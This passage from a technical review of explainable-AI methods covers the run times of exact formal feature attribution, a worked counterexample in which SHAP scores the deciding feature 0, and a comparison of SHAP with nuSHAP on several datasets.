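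In a second paper that year, Yu and colleagues measured how long exact FFA takes. They used 75 predictions by boosted trees, 15 from each of five datasets: the three sets of shrunken images, a set of news headlines and a set of tweets. Their program can look for change sets, for sufficient sets, or start with change sets and switch to sufficient sets.

| What the program looks for | Average time | Shortest | Longest |
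|---|---|---|---|
| Change sets | 5.4 hours | 9 seconds | 15.5 hours |
| Sufficient sets | 54 minutes | 2 seconds | 8.1 hours |
| Change sets, then sufficient sets | 58 minutes | 9 seconds | 8.6 hours |

Times are given as a percentage of the slowest run for each prediction, so that results from different predictions can be combined. Looking for change sets gave the smaller error for only about the first 4 per cent of the time, and looking for sufficient sets was better after that. The version that switches stayed close to the better of the two for most of the run. Even so, an exact explanation of one prediction took about an hour on average, for models with only 25 to 40 small trees per class.

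### When SHAP gives the deciding feature a score of 0

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output because they are Shapley values of a game based on the model's expected output (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

The main criticism of this game dates from 2023, when *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* judged SHAP scores by relevance, meaning whether a feature belongs to any minimal sufficient set. The early counterexamples were found by exhaustively enumerating functions, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes is possible only for a few features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the counterexamples to models whose output changes at a limited rate.

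Létoffé and colleagues work through a classifier with three features and four classes, named 0, 1, 4 and 7. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. If feature 1 is 1, the class is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the class is always one of the others. For the input (1, 1, 2), feature 1 therefore decides whether the class is 1, and features 2 and 3 are null. If all inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

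| Features fixed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The SHAP score of feature 1 is its average effect when the features arrive in a random order:

- It comes first with probability 1/3 and changes the expected output by −5/12.
- It comes just after feature 2 with probability 1/6 and changes it by −2/3.
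- It comes just after feature 3 with probability 1/6 and changes it by 1/2.
- It comes last with probability 1/3 and changes it by 1/2.

The weighted effects are −5/36, −4/36, 3/36 and 6/36, which add up to 0. The same calculation gives 1/12 for feature 2 and −1/2 for feature 3. The three scores add up to −5/12, which equals the prediction minus the average (1 − 17/12), as it should.

The problem arises partly because the calculation treats class names as quantities. Recording the output as 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and the other features a score of 0, but this correction does not work for every model.

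Such errors can also be arbitrarily large. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, generalise the two-feature example in which the deciding feature scores 0 and the null feature scores 1/4. When x₁ = 0, their model outputs 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1 and 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0. Feature 1 still scores 0, and feature 2 scores α, which can be any nonzero number.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) assume in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. Feature 1's score of exactly 0 depends on these assumptions, because its positive and negative effects have to cancel out. Feature 2's non-zero score is more robust, because learning that x₂ = 1 changes the expected output as long as x₁ and x₂ are independent and can each be 0 or 1.

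### Relevance as a test

One can defend SHAP by saying that the two games correspond to different questions, a distinction Létoffé and colleagues themselves make. Voting-power indices measure how likely a feature is to be critical, while SHAP scores measure contributions relative to the model's expected output.

The difference is easy to see in a linear model with independent features, where a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income and savings, in thousands, and approves a loan if the total is at least 60. Average income is 40 and average savings are 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 30 has a total of 70, and the SHAP scores for that total are 0 for income and 20 for savings.

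Income is still relevant, since an income of 20 would have led to a refusal. The score of 0 correctly shows that this applicant's income did not move the total away from the average, but it does not show whether the approval depended on income.

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when a null feature has a non-zero score or a relevant feature scores 0. This definition is based on the sufficiency game. Any score that adds up positive weights over a feature's minimal causes in that game avoids both errors, so using the definition to show that the sufficiency game is the right one is circular. One could equally require the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and scores based on minimal causes would generally fail that requirement.

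Part of the criticism does not depend on the choice of game. Létoffé and colleagues point out that earlier work on SHAP interprets a score of 0 as no contribution to the prediction. In the three-feature example, a reader who does the same would try to change the class by altering feature 3, which has the largest score in absolute value. Running the model on every value of features 2 and 3 confirms that this can never work. Biradar and colleagues also found that cause-based scores revealed reliance on race in models designed to hide it from SHAP and LIME.

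The relevance test is no help in choosing among cause-based scores, because the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel, responsibility and Shapley-Shubik scores all pass it.

### SHAP and nuSHAP

Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for estimating Shapley values of the sufficiency game. They used five kinds of model on ten tabular data sets and the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 50 predictions for each tabular data set and 20 for MNIST.

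They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap on the top five features, with half the weight on whether the two tools agree on the top feature. A value of 0 means no overlap, and the maximum is just under 1. The table gives the mean for each data set, or a range where the result depends on whether one ranks features by their SHAP scores or by the absolute values.

| Model | Data set | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
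|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult | 0.31–0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | corral | 0.50–0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | iris | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | mux6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect-4 | 0.19–0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | spambase | 0.41–0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | spectf | 0.19–0.20 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
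| Boosted trees | clean1 | 0.12–0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | coil2000 | 0.05–0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees | dna | 0.17–0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The tools often disagree about which features matter most, especially on the larger data sets, but Létoffé and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is essentially no correlation between the tools. Two unrelated rankings of the four features in the iris data would have an average overlap of about 0.41, half the observed value. With 12 features the average would be about 0.15, and the adult data set, which has at least that many, has an overlap of over 0.3. If the tools measure different things, their disagreement alone can't show which ranking is better.

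nuSHAP reused the inputs that SHAP had sampled so that the comparison would be fair. Its scores therefore describe sufficiency within that sample, not across all possible inputs. The reuse may also make nuSHAP look faster than it would be if it generated its own sample.

### Larger models and human readers

Most of these experiments used models with few features or small trees, and the exact methods were already slow for 100 pixels. *FAME* (2026) extends formal explanations to a larger network, a ResNet (a type of deep neural network) that classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. Exact methods are too slow for this network, so *FAME* uses approximate reasoning to find sufficient sets. But a Holler-Packel count or a Deegan-Packel score requires all the minimal sufficient sets, so a single sufficient set is not enough to compute either.

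None of these experiments tested whether people understand cause-based scores better than SHAP scores. There is some evidence that SHAP scores are hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under European data protection law, some participants found SHAP plots confusing and two thought the plots could mislead, though another said they made the model understandable. The study does not show that a list of minimal causes, or a score based on one, would have been easier to understand.

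A score can describe a model correctly without helping anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether explanations help users, and points out that an explanation must both reflect the model's reasoning accurately and lead people to understand it. It tests understanding by forward simulation, in which people try to predict what a model will do. Researchers could use the same method here by showing SHAP scores to one group and cause-based scores to another, then asking both to predict how changing a feature affects the output.
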